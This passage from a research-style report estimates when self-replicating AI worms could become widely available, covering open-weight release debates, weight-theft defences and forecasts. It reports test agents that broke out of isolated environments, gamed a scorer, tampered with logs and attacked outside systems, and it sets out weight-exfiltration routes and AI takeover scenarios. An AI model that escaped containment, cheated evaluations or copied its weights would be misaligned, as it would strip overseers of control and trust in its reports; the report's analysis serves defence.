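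China's draft revision of its technology export catalogue would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and would restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. But a commerce ministry spokesperson told Xie and Huang (2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*) that companies making AI technology open-source would get licences automatically, almost as soon as they applied. Technology that is already public would be exempt.

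Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then completed their open releases without trouble. Registration therefore seems to take a developer days rather than months. The article also lists some of the draft's numerical limits, including 10²⁶ training operations, 2 trillion parameters and a place among the world's ten most capable models.

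The ban on malicious-code technology could be much more important. The drafters may have had specialised hacking tools in mind, but a strong general model can also write and rewrite malicious code. If the ministries applied the ban to general models, it would cover those that could drive a worm, but they showed no sign of doing so in October. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) notes that anyone could already download GLM-5.3 when the ministries published the draft.

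Regulators had already consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, about tighter controls in July, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). That month Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but also for better measures against loss of control. Webster thinks Beijing hasn't decided how to balance the two. He considers a threat to Communist Party rule an unlikely reason for a clampdown, since the state already monitors the Chinese internet closely, and finds cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible one.

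Webster is probably right about this, and a serious worm would be such an attack. It would hit everyone, including Chinese companies, many of which have old, unpatched systems. But Beijing might act only after the worm had appeared, when the model behind it was already public. Still, Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing almost overnight, and no other government could delay the most likely open-weight models so easily.

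### The arguments over release

Open weights help researchers, which is a strong argument for releasing them. The experiments at Fudan, Palisade Research and Toronto all used open-weight models, because researchers need a model's weights to watch it copy them. AISI also relies on open weights for some of its safety work. *谭谈* points out that testing a model's safety costs far less than training one. Publishing the weights therefore lets universities and smaller governments check a company's claims.

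Privacy is another benefit. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records to an AI company. Nobody else can withdraw the hospital's copy or change it without warning. In June, Anthropic's customers lost access to a closed model for weeks because of a government order.

Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open models would keep power over AI from concentrating in a few companies. This is the most important argument for publishing weights in the long run, because a company or government that alone controlled the best AI could become very hard to oppose. Zuckerberg's company, Meta, also stood to gain from weakening its rivals, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. However, open weights only partly prevent this concentration, because the largest models need so much hardware that few people can run them at full capacity, and those with the most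 chips can run the most copies.

DeepSeek argues that open weights also help defenders, who can run the models locally and build new security tools. This is true of defenders who can't get the best closed models, such as the foreigners shut out of Mythos in June. Those with access to better closed models gain less.

Opponents of publishing weights object mainly to the loss of control. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has compared publishing the weights of large models to selling nuclear weapons at an electronics shop. Travis Lanham, of the security company Armadin, told Axios that an attacker can train an open-weight model against specific targets without any provider seeing it. Some Chinese officials share the concern. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, quoted by tech360.tv, warns that open-sourcing will "complicate repairs" and make it easier for criminals to train malicious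 models.

*Red Lines*, a report on Chinese AI developers, raises a different objection, warning that the spread of Chinese open models will give the Chinese Communist Party leverage over countries that depend on them and bring security flaws into those countries' systems. This is an argument against using Chinese models, and perhaps for publishing American ones such as Ergo, but it doesn't show that open release is dangerous in itself.

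Most of the benefits don't require publishing the newest model immediately. Hospitals and most researchers can use a model that is nine months old. The danger comes mainly from the most capable models, and delay gives people time to patch vulnerabilities. It is therefore better on balance to publish most models and hold back any that come close to stage three. People worried about concentrated power would lose the most, since they want the public to have the best models too.

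### What one more model adds

Developers who publish model weights often defend a release by arguing that its marginal risk is low, meaning that it adds little to the harm people could already do without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a way to assess this: identify a threat, examine the existing risk and defences, and then look for evidence that the model increases the risk. They reviewed research on several kinds of misuse and found that most of it hadn't provided such evidence.

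The approach is sensible for a single decision, such as the one to release Ergo. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line, Ergo scores 17 points below Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were already public. Somebody building a worm would probably choose Kimi, so Ergo's release seems to have added little to the risk. Keeping Ergo private would have deprived businesses of a useful model for almost no gain in safety.

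Judging each release by how much it adds to what is already public works badly as a rule for a whole industry, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If every new model is only 10% more capable than the best public one, each developer can truthfully describe its addition as small. After eight such releases, the best public model would be more than twice as capable as at the start.

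The same problem affects dates. Suppose four developers could each publish a stage-three model, the first in January and the others in March, April and September. If only the first holds back, the model becomes widely available two months later. If only the second or the third holds back, nothing changes. But if all three hold back, the delay is eight months. Assessing the three decisions separately and adding up the delays gives only two months.

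A fixed limit avoids this problem, because a model's ability to keep spreading against active defenders doesn't depend on what others have published. But a developer that was the only one to respect the limit would lose customers and might delay wide availability by only a few weeks. Such limits are therefore worth much more if the leading developers adopt them together. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek would have to be included, so an agreement between American companies alone would do little to delay open-weight models.

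## Protecting model weights from theft at leading labs

A developer that keeps its best model closed delays the spread of self-replicating AI only as long as nobody steals the weights. A stolen copy works as well as the original, and the developer may never notice the theft. Thieves who would publish the weights have the most effect on when self-replicating AI becomes widely available, but they are mostly not the thieves governments worry about.

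### Who might take the weights

Criminals could sell a model's weights or hold them to ransom. An employee might leak them for money, under blackmail, or because they believe the public should have them. Governments want them for their own spies, armies and companies. An AI agent working inside a lab could also replicate itself by copying its own weights out, with no human thief involved.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), draws on interviews with 32 experts to list 38 ways to steal a model's weights. These include exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords, breaking into buildings, tampering with equipment before delivery, and having spies apply for jobs. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods. Eight were probably feasible for states but not for criminals.

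The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and disagreed much more about physical break-ins, suppliers and human spies. They did broadly agree that insiders are a significant risk. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors this year that people using false identities had sought jobs there and that it expected more to try. It also mentions a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room.

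### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report also introduced the scale that most people now use to discuss the security of model weights. Each of its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, describes the most capable attacker a company could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | an amateur | one person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | a professional making an opportunistic attempt | one person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
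| SL3 | a cybercrime gang or an insider | ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | a leading state, in a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | one of the most capable states, treating the theft as a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

In 2024 RAND thought that SL5 wasn't yet possible and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. More than 50 people from AI labs, chip companies, data centres and government are now working on a standard for it, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* from the Institute for Security and Technology. Much of the work has to start years ahead, because it affects how companies build data centres and what hardware they buy.

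Because the security levels are defined by the attackers a company can stop, a company can drop a level without changing anything. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the report's lead author, expects AI to make less well-funded attackers increasingly dangerous. This has probably started. The gang RAND described had ten experienced hackers, and anyone can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which broke through a simulated company network for about $42 per success. Defenders also have AI, and their models are better, so the net effect isn't clear, but protections that met SL3 in 2024 may not meet it now.

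In July 2026 RAND extended the scale to the know-how behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways these secrets could leak, including some that can take only a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Such theft could help another developer catch up sooner, although it doesn't provide a working model. It is also much harder to prevent than the theft of model weights, which are a huge file.

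### Fewer copies and fewer people

The simplest protection is to store the weights in few places and give few people access to them. This is less inconvenient than it might seem, because most staff need to use the model but don't need to read the file that contains the weights. RAND recommends interfaces that let people use the model without reading the file. But some weights have ended up on researchers' own hardware and laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI.

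Anthropic's policy page (2026) lists controls of this type that the company planned for its stronger models. Employees would get only temporary access to the weights, and would need a stated reason and a colleague's approval. The list also includes fake weights that trigger an alarm when somebody accesses them.

Requiring two-person approval and limiting how many people have access work well together, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose one employee in a thousand would steal the weights if they could. The table gives the chance that the people with access include enough thieves to get past the approval rule.

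| People with access | One person can take the weights | Two people have to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 50 | 5% | 0.1% |

Cutting the number of people with access to the weights from 1,000 to 50 makes theft about 13 times less likely under single approval and more than 200 times less likely under double approval. These figures assume that employees turn to theft independently, but a state that can recruit one employee can often recruit another, and a thief may only need to trick an honest colleague into clicking "approve".

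### Encryption while the model is running

Ordinary encryption protects model weights stored on a disk, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model, and whoever controls the computer at that moment can read them. Confidential computing closes most of this gap with special hardware. The weights stay encrypted until they are inside a protected part of the chip. A separate system holds the key and releases it only after verifying that the chip is genuine and running approved software. Even the machine's administrator sees only encrypted data.

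In 2024 RAND recommended confidential computing, which uses hardware that lets only approved software access the decrypted weights. Some data-centre GPUs already support it. In October 2025 academic researchers extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the machines, so the protection works best in a well-guarded building. It also doesn't protect the weights if the approved software has a flaw or the thief is one of the people who approve software.

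### Limits on outgoing data

A frontier model's size is a useful defence, because a company can limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold it. The time a thief needs is

time = size of the weights ÷ rate at which data can leave

At 100 megabytes a second, a thief could copy a 2-terabyte model out of a lab in about 5.6 hours, which is short enough to finish overnight. At 1 megabyte a second, it would take about 23 days.

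A low limit is practical because answers are tiny compared with weights. One token is about four bytes of text, so a group of GPUs that generates 5,000 tokens a second sends out only 0.02 megabytes a second. At that rate, stealing the weights would take more than three years. The limit has to cover all traffic leaving the site, because a thief could get around a cap on each connection by opening more of them. A thief who settled for a 4-bit version of a 16-bit model would need only a quarter of the time, about six days instead of 23.

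Slowing a theft helps only if someone notices it in time. RAND says that most intrusions by the most capable attackers go undiscovered for years, so 23 days isn't long against such an attacker. A limit on network traffic also doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a pocket-sized drive. The limit protects less as good models get smaller. Qwen3.6-27B takes up 54 gigabytes at full precision, and a thief could copy out a closed model of that size in 15 hours even at 1 megabyte a second.

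### What the companies say they can stop

Anthropic has been the most explicit about what its security does not cover. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with a package of protections called ASL-3, which included limits on outgoing data. Anthropic's report on the package describes the security measures as protection against non-state attackers. The standard had previously excluded only sophisticated insiders working for a state, but that month the company extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders.

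The best outside evidence is a Financial Times report from early December 2026, summarised in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. In it, two people familiar with security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither was "even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic disputed how the report described the reviews, and said that RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems.

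Anthropic's own statements support something very close to that rating, though the objection to its precision is fair. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, but Anthropic excludes sophisticated ones. Its August risk report also called states with newly discovered software flaws "out of scope" and said that no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework requires stronger security for models with "High" abilities. It lists types of controls, such as access management and several layers of defence, but doesn't commit the company to a RAND security level. According to Constantin, OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put parts of its offices behind turnstiles.

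Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 uses RAND's scale to recommend about SL2 for a model that gives hackers serious help, SL3 for one that greatly speeds up AI research and SL4 for one that can automate that research. SL2 seems much too low for a model that could drive a worm, since a single professional with more than $10,000 might get past it.

In its 2025 framework, Meta promises to protect its most dangerous models as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable, which leaves the company to decide how much protection is enough. Constantin reports that Meta staff outside the Superintelligence Lab can't enter the lab's building, and that even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

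DeepSeek publishes the weights of its leading models, so theft matters mainly before release. Outsiders have had one look at its security, in January 2025, when the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million lines of records, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it quickly after Wiz reported it.

| Company | What it says about protecting weights | What outsiders have reported |
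|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | protects against non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders | at or just below SL3 |
| OpenAI | stronger controls for models with "High" abilities | at or just below SL3 |
| Google DeepMind | SL2 to SL4, depending on the ability | not part of the reported reviews |
| Meta | as much as is feasible and commercially practicable | restricted building, no reported rating |
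| DeepSeek | publishes its leading models | an open database in 2025 |

Only the first two rows have anything like an independent rating, and it comes from anonymous sources through a newspaper.

### Why replication no longer triggers stronger security

Under the companies' safety frameworks, if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company should have certain protections in place before going further. Autonomous replication was one of these abilities in Anthropic's 2023 policy, but the 2024 version made it a "checkpoint" that led only to more testing and faster preparation.

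According to the record of past changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company wanted some threshold while it worked out what the real threats were, and later concluded that replication "at the levels we initially considered" didn't justify ASL-3. That view was defensible in 2024, because the original threshold was close to a model copying itself to a computer prepared for the test, which does little harm.

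Anthropic removed its low threshold for replication without setting a higher one. The February 2026 version has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but none for replication or hacking. A stage-three worm could therefore run on a model that had crossed none of Anthropic's thresholds. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), finds it odd to leave hacking out of the core threats.

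OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards only against harms that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either irreversible or too fast to respond to. OpenAI decided that autonomous replication didn't yet meet all five criteria and moved it to a list of research topics. The gap is smaller than at Anthropic, because OpenAI still tracks hacking, and a model that spreads by breaking into computers would probably reach the hacking threshold first. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, had a threshold for a model that could earn money and rent computers to run more copies of itself, but the next version also dropped replication.

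A successful worm now looks plausible and would be hard to reverse, and the tests at Palisade Research and in Toronto show that parts of the risk can be measured. OpenAI's own criteria therefore seem to support putting replication back on its list of tracked risks.

#### The argument about insiders

Anthropic's reason for excluding insiders is also weak for replication. The company was concerned about help with biological weapons, and argued that this danger arises when many people can use a model without safeguards. It thought a trick that bypasses the filters was more likely than theft to cause this, and added that few employees could steal the weights.

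The argument works if the thief keeps the model to themselves, but a single insider who posts the weights online gives everyone a model without safeguards. The excluded group may not be small, since it could include people at the cloud companies whose computers run the models.

#### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's February 2026 policy recommends roughly SL4 for the whole industry once AI can dramatically speed up research. Anthropic says it may soon cross its threshold for this capability, but the reported reviews put its security at least one level below SL4. It hasn't promised to reach SL4 by itself. In explaining the policy, Anthropic says that some protections against states would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone.

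It also argues that a careful company that paused would let less careful ones set the pace. This is a reasonable argument against pausing but a poorer excuse for weak security, because a company can hire guards, buy better hardware and cut the number of people with access whatever its competitors do. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs could do much more and that the government should require it.

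### Deadlines under the White House accord

The US government has so far relied on voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

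Auditors with access to internal systems could settle disputes like the one over RAND's rating. Whether they do will depend largely on whether the standards cover the protection of weights and whether the auditors can publish their findings. The companies are also due to hire the auditors a month before the standards are ready. The accord doesn't bind Moonshot or Z.ai, but this matters less for theft than for publication, since those companies already publish the weights of their best models.

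### Leaks and thefts so far

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted them on a public forum. In January 2024 a compressed copy of a Mistral model appeared on Hugging Face, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of a customer had leaked it. RAND regards at least one of these, and perhaps both, as the irreversible leak of a model that was then among the best. Neither leak required hacking, because both came from people the companies had trusted with the weights.

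Other known cases involve secrets rather than weights. In 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum and took details of the company's technology. The New York Times made the breach public in July 2024. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres to benefit Chinese companies. He had uploaded the files over about a year.

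In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had used a flaw to get a key to its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, one of the models was Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks without the filters that block biological risks. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of finding out. The contractors didn't take the model's weights, so they could no longer use it once their key stopped working.

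There appears to be no public report of anyone stealing the weights of a leading closed model in 2025 or 2026. The main public warning from American agencies concerns distillation, as Townsend (2026) describes in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. The lack of reported thefts is good evidence that nobody has leaked such a model, because thousands of people would have downloaded it. It is only weak evidence against secret theft. Several national security experts told RAND that the public never hears about the vast majority of attacks by the most capable states.

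The law doesn't require much disclosure either. California's 2025 AI safety law requires large developers to report the theft of weights to the state if it leads to death or injury. Anthropic (2026) has proposed a broader rule that would count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical incident.

### The July 2026 incidents at OpenAI

Most protections are designed to stop human thieves. The behavior of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 showed that a lab also has to worry about the systems it is testing.

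The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, each in its own supposedly isolated environment. Between July 7 and 13, about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face that lasted several days. This account comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They say that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

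The agents seem to have acted mainly to learn how the test was scored. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), they found a way to cheat on every task within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it, and tried to tamper with logs.

On July 19, according to OpenAI, five agents used this work to run commands on the company's research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private code for grading the evaluations. There appears to be no report that agents took any model's weights or tried to copy themselves in either incident. It isn't clear how close the research computers were to any weights.

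The incidents are fairly strong evidence that agents can get through a leading lab's internal barriers, work together without permission and keep going for days before anyone stops them, although they are not a case of self-replication. An agent trying to steal its own weights would need the same skills. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't think better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

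Anthropic has had related failures. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models got into real computer systems because an outside company's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Mowshowitz notes that the models had this access in 141,006 runs, and that Anthropic didn't notice until the events at OpenAI prompted a review. In its August risk report, Anthropic argues that it would probably catch a model trying to copy itself out. Mowshowitz isn't convinced that this will hold for future models, and these runs are a good reason for doubt. But a lab presumably watches its weights more closely than it watches a contractor's test environment.

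### How theft and leaks change the date

If a state steals a model's weights and keeps them secret, only one more organisation has the model. A public leak makes the weights available to everyone, either almost immediately after the closed model's release or before it. Mowshowitz notes that in August Anthropic had a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that it intended only for internal use. If someone had leaked it, the public would have had a better model than Anthropic's customers had.

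Amateurs, criminals and angry or idealistic employees are the most likely to publish weights, and RAND puts all of them at security level 3 (SL3) or below. The leading labs are already roughly at SL3. Moving to SL4 would do a great deal to keep models away from foreign governments but much less to delay wide availability. The most valuable improvement for delaying wide availability would be better protection against insiders and business partners, who were the source of the LLaMA and Mistral leaks.

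Secret theft can still lead to wide availability later. The WannaCry worm used attack code from the US National Security Agency. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had obtained the code and published it in April 2017, a month before the worm appeared. A government could also pass stolen weights to a domestic company, which might use them to train a better open-weight model. Open-weight models would then lag less behind the leading labs' models, and outsiders might not know why.

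#### Does security matter when open models are months behind?

A leak can bring the date forward only if it happens before an open-weight model catches up. Let p be the chance per year that somebody leaks a model of the required ability, counting all the labs that have one, and let L be the open-weight lag in years. The chance of a leak in time is about p × L, and an average leak saves half the lag. So for small risks

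average time by which leaks bring the date forward ≈ p × L² ÷ 2

The next table uses the exact version of this calculation.

| Chance of a public leak per year | Six-month lag | Two-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 days | 5 weeks |
| 20% | 10 days | nearly 5 months |
| 50% | 4 weeks | 11 months |

A 5% to 20% chance per year that a leading closed model leaks seems reasonable. Nobody has leaked one in almost three years, but more people now work with such models and the motive to steal them is stronger. If open models are about six months behind, there would be a 3% to 11% chance of a leak within those six months, and a leak would bring the date of wide availability forward by three months on average. Leaks therefore bring the expected date forward by only two to ten days.

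A leak would also help people with a lot of hardware more than others at first, because the largest closed models are too big for a hobbyist to run at home or for a worm to carry to ordinary computers. People with enough hardware could use a leaked model to train smaller ones, without the developer filtering their requests or suspending their accounts.

Better security can do little to delay self-replicating AI as long as Chinese companies publish models this close to the frontier, though it is still worthwhile for other reasons, including keeping the strongest models away from hostile states. If Beijing stopped these companies from publishing, the lag could stretch to years, and the labs' security would become one of the main things keeping a stage-three model out of public hands.

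## Estimating the date and the dispute over arrival before 2030

The same formula gives the date of wide availability for each stage of self-replication:

date of wide availability = frontier date + shortest delay

The frontier date is when a developer first releases a model that can reach the stage. The shortest delay is the wait for open release, a public leak or independent development, whichever comes first. The companies with the best models don't publish their weights, so the wait for open release is usually very long. Unless a leak comes sooner, the date depends on the open-weight lag, which is currently about four to seven months for hacking. An attacker also needs a harness and hardware, which the formula leaves out.

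### Stages one and two

Stage one was widely available by May 2026, about three months after the release of the first closed model that did well in Palisade Research's test.

The weights needed for stage two became available before the harness, which Guan and colleagues have kept private. But they described its main parts, and a competent programmer with a good coding agent could probably build something similar. Ordinary criminals will probably have a stage-two worm during 2027, if they don't already. This is a guess, because anyone who builds one has good reason to keep it secret.

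Researchers have shown both stages only under test conditions, and the dispute about 2030 is over stage three, lasting growth against active defenders.

### A worked date for stage three

If a closed model reaches stage three in July 2027, stage three would become widely available in November 2027 with a four-month lag, or in February 2028 with a seven-month lag.

The same sum also works backwards. The next table gives the latest frontier date that would still lead to wide availability before 2030.

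| Open-weight lag | Latest frontier date |
|---|---|
| 4 months | end of August 2029 |
| 7 months | end of May 2029 |
| 9 months | end of March 2029 |
| 12 months | end of December 2028 |
| 24 months | end of December 2027 |

With a seven-month lag, the most capable models would have to reach stage three by the end of May 2029, two and a half years from now, for self-replicating AI to be widely available before 2030.

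The trends in time horizons suggest that this is probably long enough. Combining three plausible task lengths with three doubling times gives nine frontier dates for stage three, from July 2027 to August 2030, and eight of them fall before June 2029. However, models do much worse on messy real work than on benchmarks. Adding a year for this leaves five of the nine dates before June 2029, and adding two years leaves none. The nine combinations aren't equally likely, so these counts aren't probabilities, but they show how much the estimate depends on the allowance for messy work.

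### Which input matters most?

The base case assumes a frontier date of July 2027, a six-month lag and no leak, which gives a wide-availability date of January 2028. The next table changes one input at a time. All the figures are illustrative.

| Change | Date of wide availability |
|---|---|
| Frontier date anywhere from July 2027 to August 2030 | January 2028 to February 2031 |
| Lag anywhere from 4 to 9 months | November 2027 to April 2028 |
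| Chance of a public leak anywhere from 5% to 50% a year | 2 days to 4 weeks before January 2028, on average |
| Chinese developers stop publishing, and the lag grows to 12–24 months | July 2028 to July 2029 |
| All developers stop publishing, with a 20% chance of a leak per year | even odds by August 2030 |
| All developers stop publishing, with a 10% chance of a leak per year | even odds by February 2034 |

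Without a ban on open release, the result depends most on the frontier date, which moves it by three years. The lag moves it by five months, and leaks move it by less than one month.

A ban that every leading developer obeyed would matter even more. It would also make leaks important, because no open-weight model would be about to catch up. A 10% chance of a leak each year would mean a 23% chance of at least one between July 2027 and the end of 2029, and a 20% chance each year would mean 43%. These figures are probably too low for a long ban, since more companies would have such a model each year and a stolen copy would be worth more.

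A leak to a small group might not immediately make self-replicating AI widely available. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, suggests that authorities might still stop the weights from spreading further, but that it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made more copies.

LEAP's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) comes closest to estimating the chance of a ban. LEAP regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) and members of the public about AI. In May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 25% chance by 2028. The American order against Anthropic's models in June didn't count, because the company had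 already released them.

The 50% figure is much too high as an estimate of the chance of a ban that would delay self-replicating AI, because a brief restriction on one closed model would make the forecast come true. The question also leaves out China, where developers make most of the leading open-weight models.

### Forecasts about the most capable models

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, includes an event close to stage three. Staff at a fictional American company find in January 2027 that their newest model, if it escaped, might be able to survive on its own by hacking into servers, installing copies of itself and evading detection. The company keeps the model private, so this is a forecast of the frontier date, not of wide availability.

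In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the scenario's authors, estimated that the world was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The scenario places the escape-capable model in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At the slower pace, the model would take 23 to 30 months and arrive between March and October 2027, a range that includes the July 2027 date in the worked example.

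The formal forecasts are for a different event, the arrival of "Automated Coder", which is the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. One of the forecasting methods uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo puts uplift at 2 today and at 20 for an Automated Coder, with a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

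The starting value is doubtful. Anthropic's employees estimated an uplift of about 4 in an April survey, but METR measured only 1.04 to 1.2 in a study, though it thought these figures were too low. Starting from 1.2, the same method gives May 2029. Kokotajlo got dates similar to the first estimate when he used other methods. The forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't account for governments slowing it down. One co-author gives only a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030.

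Forecasts of an Automated Coder are useful indirect evidence about when a stage-three worm could arrive, because a model that can manage a large software project for months without help has much of the persistence such a worm needs. The evidence is indirect because a company could have an Automated Coder without having a model that can outlast defenders.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark made a bolder prediction in May. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives a better than 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no humans involved. Such a system could probably also reach stage three, in which case a seven-month lag would make stage three widely available by July 2029.

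#### Christiano's warning

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, opened a series of lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and people who want to stop them are as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). Christiano put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

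A few days later, Christiano gave estimates for the next year alone in an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the risk of takeover closer to 10% than to 1%, and thought there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence if developers didn't slow down.

None of these figures is a forecast of wide availability. A takeover could begin inside one company, without anybody publishing or leaking the weights. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises a scenario of this kind from the interview, where a swarm of agents gains control of the company that made it and then copies itself outside the company. Self-replicating AI could also become widely available without a takeover, if thousands of people had worms that did a lot of damage but never threatened a government.

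Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence implies at least the same chance that a model will be able to reach stage three by November 2027, if nobody slows down. An AI that could overthrow a government could certainly keep copies running while security teams hunted them. Adding the usual seven-month lag to that date would be misleading, because after a jump that large, open-weight developers might need much longer to catch up, or the new system might help them do it in weeks.

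### Forecasts of escape, spread and theft

The *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a scenario that branches off from *AI 2027*, made the most specific prediction, which can now be checked. In the scenario, developers in early 2026 build the first model that can replicate across cloud computers without human control. About six months later, somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Rogue AIs then multiply to about 100,000 by November 2026, with 70% trying to make money and 20% waging cyberwarfare.

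The first part was fairly close. Claude Opus 4.6 showed most of the necessary skills in February 2026, and by May open-weight models were copying themselves onto machines they had broken into. The second part was wrong, since there appears to be no documented case of such an AI spreading outside a laboratory. This is probably partly because the models weren't yet good enough to survive in real conditions and partly because hardly anybody tried. The mistake is a reason not to assume that an outbreak will follow soon after the ability becomes public.

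Several other forecasts seem to be about stage three but predict easier or different events. In *AI Warning Signs*, a play-money prediction market, a few traders gave an 82% chance in 2025 that an AI would "self-replicate on the open internet like a computer virus" before 2030. The rules require an AI system to replicate onto at least 50 devices without continued human control. At least ten must belong to somebody other than the main owner, and at least one copy must itself reproduce. A worm could meet these conditions in a day and disappear the next, so the event is much easier than lasting growth. It is harder in another way, because an outbreak must occur and be reported by credible sources, while a capability can be widely available before anybody uses it.

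By July 2025, three people on the forecasting platform Metaculus had produced a median estimate of May 13, 2026 for the question *Date of the first AI model capable of autonomous self-replication* (2024). Palisade Research published its results in May 2026, but with only three forecasters, the match was probably luck.

In September, 14 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the Hugging Face incident swarm be confirmed* (2026) gave a 7% chance that someone would confirm before 2027 that OpenAI's agents stole any of the company's model weights during the July incident. An unconfirmed theft wouldn't count.

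State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes two relevant predictions for the coming year. The first is that an agent already in use will copy itself outside its environment and keep operating after the original shuts down. This would count even if the agent copied only its text files and not its model. The second is that a cyberattack led by AI will steal the complete weights of a closed frontier model from a leading lab. A leak by an employee wouldn't count, and a theft wouldn't make the weights widely available if the thief kept them secret.

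The team behind the report has graded 69 of its past predictions and counted 33 of them, or 48%, as correct. The predictions range from film awards to chip companies, so 48% shouldn't be taken as the probability of either event. In 2024 the team correctly predicted that within a year an open model would surpass OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning tests.

LEAP also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050 and a 25% chance that, if one happens, it happens by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 15% chance of one by 2031. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. An AI worm could cause one, but it would have to be extremely destructive. NotPetya did more than $10 billion of damage, about a tenth of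 LEAP's dollar threshold.

News coverage can make this harder to follow. Zhou and Freeman's projection covers only stage one on cheaper hardware, but Landymore (2026), whose article *Anthropic Warns "AI Worms" Will Infect Your Smart Home Devices* is based on it, reports that AI worms may be just months away from taking over smart homes.

### How recent forecasts erred

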